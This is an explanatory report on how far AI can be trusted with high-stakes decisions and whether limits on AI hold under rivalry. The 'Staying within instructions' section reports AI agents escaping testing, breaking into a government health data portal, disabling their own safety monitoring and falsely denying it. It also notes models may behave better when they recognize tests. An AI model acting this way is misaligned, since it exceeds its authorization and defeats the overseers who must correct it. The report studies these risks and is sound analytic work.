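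Planting errors is also the most direct way to measure whether oversight works. Suppose a hospital adds 40 wrong prescriptions a month to those its doctors check, and a pharmacist stops any that get through. If the doctors catch 24, they probably miss about 40% of real errors too, as long as the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

Requiring a minimum time per case would at least prevent an insurer from rejecting claims in 1.2 seconds. The waiting condition in Buçinca's experiment lasted only 30 seconds, so it is weak evidence for longer delays in real work. A doctor can also let the time pass without thinking about the case, and a patient with a blood infection can't always wait. A limit on the number of cases each overseer handles in a day might work better, since it removes the reward for rushing.

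Regulators can also loosen oversight in stages as a system builds up a record. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterward. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

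The pilot is too new to have shown whether this works. Its stages are long enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and reversible, but six serious errors per 1,000 patients would be far too many for a drug that can kill. A riskier system would need much longer stages and a rule that returned it to full approval after a serious error. Utah could also plant test errors in the weekly sample to find out whether doctors who have read hundreds of correct prescriptions still notice a wrong one.

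## How well AI decides when the stakes are high

How closely people need to supervise an AI system depends on how well it decides without them. Researchers have measured this mostly for decisions people make many times a day, such as reading a breast scan. They have only simulations for the rarest and most serious decisions, such as how to respond to a nuclear attack.

### Medicine

The largest randomized trial of AI in breast screening took place in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared about 53,000 women screened with AI to about 53,000 screened without it. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, the AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and marked suspicious areas for them.

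| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in detection is probably real and came without extra false alarms. The fall in cancers between screenings is less certain. The news site ecancer reported it as a 12% reduction, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. In earlier results from the trial, AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

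*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system working alone with human readers on almost 116,000 screenings at five services. For every 1,000 women, the AI detected 9.3 cancers and the first human reader detected 7.5. But the AI also flagged 65 women for further tests, while the reader flagged 55. A health service has to decide whether finding about two more cancers is worth ten more callbacks, and many would say yes.

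*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI looks for one kind of abnormality in an image. Diagnosing a patient from scratch is more open-ended. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI systems and doctors on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. Each had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's best system was right 85.5% of the time, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, so their score understates their ability. All the patients were seriously ill, so the test could not show how often the AI would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

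Evidence from ordinary patients is more modest. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The clinicians still made the final decisions. According to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records, clinicians with the model made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterward. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

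### Law

Most legal decisions can't be checked against a later outcome, as a cancer screening result can, so experiments tend to measure how AI differs from judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did.

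Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed. People who want courts to apply the law as written might prefer GPT-4o anyway, while those who think a good judge sometimes softens the law would prefer the judges. The experiment can't show which view is right.

In a later experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, a question with detailed rules and therefore a clearer standard. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the law or the facts wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner still doubts that AI will replace judges, partly because the arguments a model gives may not be what produced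 its decision. In a case that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

AI seems less consistent when a case calls for judgments about people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models see victims as more moral than other people, and whether a person's prestige sways them. The models were modestly fairer than people on some measures, but they favored victims more strongly. Their answers also varied too much between models, and between runs of the same model, for courts to use them yet. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein also conclude that language models are not ready for judges to use, even to interpret a contract or statute.

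### Forecasting

Almost every important decision depends on predictions, which are easy to score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
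|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That doesn't prove the teams were equally good, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different set of questions. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in a September tournament open to everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

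Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a blog post by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The blogger says AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, but is sometimes overconfident and misses connections other forecasters would make.

These contests are also a poor test of how well bots forecast unlikely events. Suppose a bot gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters whose true chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case the bot would score slightly better than a forecaster who gave the correct odds.

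### Simulated wars

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions by advising the people who make them, so researchers have tested what language models recommend in invented crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models by having copies of each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their instructions had probably affected the results. Instructions made a large difference in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), where Elbaum and Panter ran a similar game with a small model and told it to think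 about de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, though in two of them the simulation had randomly escalated a model's less extreme choice to imitate an accident.

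The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that used nuclear weapons may have just been playing to win. Deadlines also made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games (counting a game against itself as two) and in all eight with a deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

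*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the models gave about 380,000 answers to different versions of them. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22% of answers.

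Part of the contrast with Payne's 95% arises because he counted games instead of individual answers. The two sides in his simulation made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include one. The rest of the contrast probably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the choice of models.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A president who asked such a system for advice might get a different answer by asking again. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

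These simulations are good evidence that a model can recommend a nuclear strike and that its advice can change for poor reasons. They can't show how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis, because nobody knows which set of rules a real crisis would resemble. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same task, so their results don't show that AI is more dangerous than human leaders. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an earlier simulation of a conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models were sometimes more aggressive.

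### Testing for rare failures

Even a perfect record in realistic tests says little about failures that are very rare. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, its developers need about three million clean tests, which would take more than 8,000 years at one test a day. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 4.7 million.

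The Swedish trial was very large for a medical trial, with about 53,000 women in the AI group. Even if the AI had caused no deaths among them, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 18,000, which would be a serious problem for a program that screens millions of women a year.

Simulators can run millions of tests quickly, but the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a model's failures depend on the crisis, asking it about the same crisis 1,000 times is closer to one test than to 1,000. The 380,000 answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment covered only 151 scenarios, so even if every answer had been faultless, the experiment could easily have missed a type of crisis that makes up 2% of real ones.

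Rarity also makes warnings unreliable. A system might check for a nuclear attack every day and never miss one, but raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, then over a million days the system would correctly report about one attack and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be right, even though the system was correct on 99.9% of days.

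The system would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million days for half of its alarms to be right. Showing that it had reached that rate would take the same three million clean tests. A second detector whose errors were independent of the first's would help much sooner. If each raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days, so an alarm from both would be right about half the time.

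### When every copy makes the same mistake

The second detector helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, an alarm from both would be right only about one time in 500. The detectors could share false alarms like this if they used the same AI model to interpret their data, even if they had separate sensors.

The same problem affects hospitals. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a patient with the same unusual allergy, and each doctor has an independent 2% chance of prescribing a dangerous drug. About 20 patients would get it. If every hospital used the same AI system, and there was a 1% chance that it handled this allergy wrongly, the average would fall to ten patients, but there would be a 1% chance that all 1,000 got the drug and a 99% chance that none did.

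Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The developer of shared software can also correct a known error everywhere at once, but that helps little if the first error starts a war.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A general would therefore have less reason for confidence if three models agreed than if three independent experts did.

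### Staying within instructions

A system skilled enough to make good decisions can still do something its operators never authorized. The best-known case in 2026 was the escape of OpenAI's test agents, but by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

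In two other cases, OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation. When the stakes are high, an operator who relies on monitoring to catch errors could miss them if an agent weakens it.

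Nineteen cases don't give a failure rate, because OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks and some misbehavior may have gone unnoticed. A company that publishes its incidents can also look worse than one that doesn't. The cases do show that such behavior happens outside artificial experiments.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. The tests found the problem and the company acted on it, which is reassuring. But the case shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy than an older one, so a hospital or army can't assume that a good safety record carries over to an upgrade.

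Misbehavior of this kind also weakens the evidence from clean tests. The 3/n rule assumes a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model can recognize a test and behave better during it, even three million clean results might not show how it would behave in use.

### Which decisions the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest where people make the same kind of decision many times and soon find out whether they were right.

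| Decision | Can anyone check the answer? | Are there many similar cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a breast scan | Yes, usually within two years | Yes, millions a year |
| Diagnosing an illness | Often, though some patients recover without a firm diagnosis | Yes, except for rare diseases |
| Forecasting ordinary events | Yes, usually within months | Yes |
| Applying a clear legal rule | Yes, if experts agree on the rule | Yes |
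| Choosing a prison sentence | Only in part, because experts disagree about what offenders deserve | Yes |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Not safely | No |
| Approving a much more capable AI model | Perhaps too late | No |

A hospital, court or government can compare AI with people on the first four and expect a useful answer. The last two have too few cases for that, and a mistake could be too severe to learn from.

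Even when the stakes are high, researchers can test parts of a decision. For example, countries launch hundreds of rockets into space every year, so an army can measure how often an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack. But no nuclear-armed country has ever come under nuclear attack, so there are no past cases to test whether the system would be right to recommend retaliation.

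## Whether limits can hold when rivals gain by breaking them

A country could accept every argument for caution and still refuse to be the only one to act on them. If it stops work on superintelligence, a rival may build one first. If it requires an officer to approve every strike, an enemy whose drones choose their own targets may shoot sooner. Both limits last only if the countries that could break them have reasons not to.

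### Racing and pausing as a game

Game theory studies choices in which one side's best move depends on what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses it to question the common view that racing is always in a country's interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which launched the petition for a ban, but the paper gives its formulas, so readers can check the results.

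In the model, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. A state that pauses moves slowly enough to remove that risk. One of them eventually wins either way, so a pause is a delay for safety, far short of a permanent ban.

Four other things affect the outcome:

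- **Capability gap:** How far one state is ahead of the other.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** How much the loser misses out on, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- **Cost of losing control (C):** How bad a catastrophe would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** How unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a lead or a burst of speed is less likely to decide who wins.

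A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × [s − (1 − s) × C] + chance of losing × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own system would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's system would be safe. Each chance is 0.85 if the state building that system races and 1 if it pauses.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses then wins 82% of the time. If a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The table shows a state's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

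| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result reverses if a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good (C = 10).

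| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −1.04 |
| Race | −0.53 | −1.08 |

Now pausing is better whatever the rival does. Even if the rival races, pausing helps slightly by lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A moratorium between these two states would need no enforcement, since neither would gain by breaking it.

When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to copy the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it sees at least a 79% chance that its rival will pause too. At C = 5, a 20% chance is enough. Inspections could therefore determine whether moderately worried governments pause, while very worried governments could manage with much weaker inspections.

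The formulas also show what would make a moratorium easier to reach.

| Conditions, with equal rivals | Racing is always best if C is below | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

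A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would thus do some of the work of a treaty.

An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 3. The leader does best by pausing, because it will probably win anyway. But the other state will race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If the United States is well ahead of China, it might want to pause but be unable to get China to join.

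The most important number in the model, C, is also the hardest to estimate. On this scale a safe defeat counts as 0 when the winner takes everything, so C is close to zero for leaders who think living under a rival's domination would be nearly as bad as extinction, and they will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing evidence that includes opinion polls, the 2023 open letter and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which suggests such fears can fade when a government changes.

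The model also has only two players, who choose once, while real governments can watch each other and change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make pausing harder. They also note that a government has rivals at home, so a president facing an election might choose a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. The paper refutes the claim that self-interest always favors racing, but it can't show that today's governments are worried enough to stop.

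### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Another way to stop a race is to make winning it less likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, proposed that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would first spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks, and if necessary physically attack its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat already exists, because data centers are large and hard to defend.

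In the first payoff table, racing alone is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50. A 13% chance that sabotage leaves the racing state with nothing would make racing alone worth slightly less than pausing. Deterrence might therefore work even if most sabotage failed.

Critics doubt that states could see enough to carry out the threat at the right time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that a decisive advance might come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't photograph. A government could miss the advance and act too late, or misread an ordinary data center and attack for no reason. David Abecassis of MIRI pointed out that deterrence also needs a clear line that a rival must not cross and enough time to respond if it does, which rapid recursive self-improvement might not allow.

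Sabotage may also only postpone the danger. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger, secret program. A state whose data centers were attacked could likewise disperse them or put them underground, and a nuclear-armed state might retaliate. Supporters rightly reply that nuclear deterrence has also worked with unclear lines and imperfect information, but nuclear powers deter each other from launching weapons, which is a single, unmistakable act, whereas companies train better AI models all the time.

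### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have more experience with limits on weapons than with limits on superintelligence. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, meeting in Peru, US president Joe Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

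The 2022 promise is wider than the later statement by Biden and Xi because it includes the word "informing". An AI system that interprets satellite warnings informs the decision even if a president makes it. The later statement covers only the decision itself, so a country could comply while relying on AI for everything its president knows about an attack. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections.

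In a December 2024 law, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The law sets no penalty for breaking this policy. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

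A United Nations (UN) General Assembly resolution in late 2025 urged nuclear-armed states to keep their command systems under human control and warned of the risks of adding AI to them. More than 110 countries voted for it and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The American vote suggests that nuclear powers prefer promises they can interpret for themselves. It doesn't prove that the earlier promises were insincere, because a government can support human control and still not want other countries to define what that control requires.

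Rivals may still keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons, because leaders have little to gain from giving that decision away. During the Cold War, Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before they could respond. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that they considered a fully automatic system for retaliation. They instead built one called Perimeter, which left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. They did this without a treaty requiring it, because an automatic system could have destroyed their own country by mistake.

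### Autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons, the incentives mostly favor breaking a limit. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself has an advantage. An army that uses such drones also risks much less than one that automates nuclear retaliation, because a drone that chooses the wrong target may kill civilians but probably won't destroy the country that launched it.

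A 2023 Pentagon directive requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A United Nations transcript shows that a group of government experts working under the treaty adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The report set out elements for an agreement. Campaigners wanted governments to spend the next year turning these elements into a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's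 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on AI weapons, but the convention's review conference in November 2026 did not agree to them. Most of the other members supported work toward a treaty. However, the conference decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members could block it. Løvold reports from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

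Russia led the opposition. The United States was also reluctant to commit to a binding treaty, though diplomats said its delegates had looked for a compromise. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to the Romanian news channel Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026). Many of the countries that resisted binding rules are developing the weapons.

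The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the conference a "significant achievement", but Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that governments had agreed to keep talking for a 14th year. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The consensus rule matters more than the change of wording, because Russia could block a finished text in 2028 as it blocked negotiations in 2026.

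Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one elsewhere. In October 2026, 163 states backed negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Governments banned cluster munitions through a separate process in 2008, and more than 100 countries joined the ban. But Russia, Ukraine and the United States did not, and Russia and Ukraine have since used those weapons in their war. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise restrain many countries but few of those most likely to use them.

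### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits by refusing to let armies use their AI for certain purposes. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for defense work ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

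Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current models are not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to help make them more reliable. Better AI could remove this objection, but it would strengthen the objection to surveillance. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal.

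Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the same case more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company shouldn't become part of military systems while keeping a private veto. This is a good objection to letting companies make military policy, but a less convincing defense of "all lawful uses", because no treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons and, in Amodei's view, surveillance law has not caught up with AI.

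On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and told military contractors not to do any business with it. Three days earlier, he had also threatened to use a law that would have forced Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

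The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In August, the California court found the government's actions illegal. It concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and that the government had no real basis for fearing sabotage. Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

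A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on the second law in September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted under its contracts. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with installed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

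Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless the ruling changes, the department can bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The ruling still allows other federal agencies to use Anthropic's models.

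Anthropic kept its limits but lost most of the department's classified AI work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of that work had moved to other suppliers by September. This matches what the first payoff table would predict for a company that holds back while its rivals don't. But OpenAI says its own contracts with the department forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If every leading supplier insisted on such terms, the department could not escape them by switching suppliers, though it might still break them. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see how the department was using Claude.

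### How well anyone can check

A government that suspects its rivals of breaking a limit will be reluctant to keep to it. Some of the limits in these disputes are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Limit | What outsiders can check | What they would miss | How quickly someone could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set size | Chip sales, large buildings, electricity use | More efficient algorithms, small scattered clusters | Weeks or months |
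| A human decides on any nuclear launch | Published policy, some exercises | Whether leaders judge the AI's advice or just follow it | Minutes, in a crisis |
| A human approves each drone attack | The drone, its sensors and its radio link | Which software it runs | Minutes, with an update |
| A company's limits on military use | The contract, if it is public | What the army does with the model | At once |

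Large training runs are the easiest to check, because inspectors can look for the chips, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, argued in 2025 that limits on AI in nuclear systems would be hard to verify. A permitted system and a forbidden one may differ only in their software. To examine that software, inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy attack those systems. The country could also install different software after the inspectors left. Even with perfect access, inspectors couldn't tell whether a president with ten minutes to decide would question the computer's advice.

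Drones raise the same problem in much larger numbers. A drone that can recognize a tank and suggest an attack needs only a small software change to attack without human approval. Inspectors could tell from the hardware that a drone with no way to receive orders after launch has no pilot, but finding a radio link wouldn't prove that anyone uses it.

Two agreements from 1972 show how much verification can matter. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and both largely complied. But both put more warheads on each missile, which the agreement did not limit. The Biological Weapons Convention, from the same year, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up the largest secret biological weapons program in history.

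If training runs were limited, states could still improve their algorithms, much as the superpowers added warheads under the first agreement. Limits on a drone's software resemble the second agreement.

### What the two governments want

The ability to check a limit is of little use if governments don't want one, and neither the United States nor China has called for a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that his government would only encourage superintelligence, and the accord he signed with AI companies that month sets no limit on what they may build. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI.

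China has been more supportive of international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI, and a safety framework it published that September warned that people could lose control of advanced systems. Neither document proposed stopping or limiting the development of superintelligence, and the framework is nonbinding guidance for developers. Chinese companies are also openly pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

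The United States said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. In the model's terms, both governments seem to consider the harm from losing control too small to justify stopping alone, and neither has tried to find out whether the other would stop too.

### Which limits have held

As far as anyone knows, no country has let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. No treaty enforces this limit, and compliance is nearly impossible to verify. It has probably held because a country that broke it would gain little and could be destroyed, so each government has reason to keep it whatever its rivals do. The second payoff table shows this situation. The limit is weakest where AI only advises, because faster warnings offer an advantage and a leader can come to depend on them without breaking any promise.

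Governments have failed to agree on a binding limit on autonomous weapons, and armies are adopting more autonomy because it helps them win. Anthropic's restrictions survived as company policy, but they didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI elsewhere. In both cases, whoever held back alone ended up worse off, and the others had little reason to follow.

A limit on superintelligence would be the easiest of these to check but is the furthest from being adopted, so ease of checking alone hasn't decided which limits governments accept. Their beliefs about what they would lose by breaking a limit seem to matter more. If American and Chinese leaders came to see an uncontrolled superintelligence as they see an accidental nuclear war, each side would have its own reason to stop, and inspections could reassure them while they were still unsure of each other. If they keep seeing it mainly as a prize,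 they would be under constant pressure to cheat on a treaty, and the record of limits on weapons gives little reason to expect the treaty to survive.
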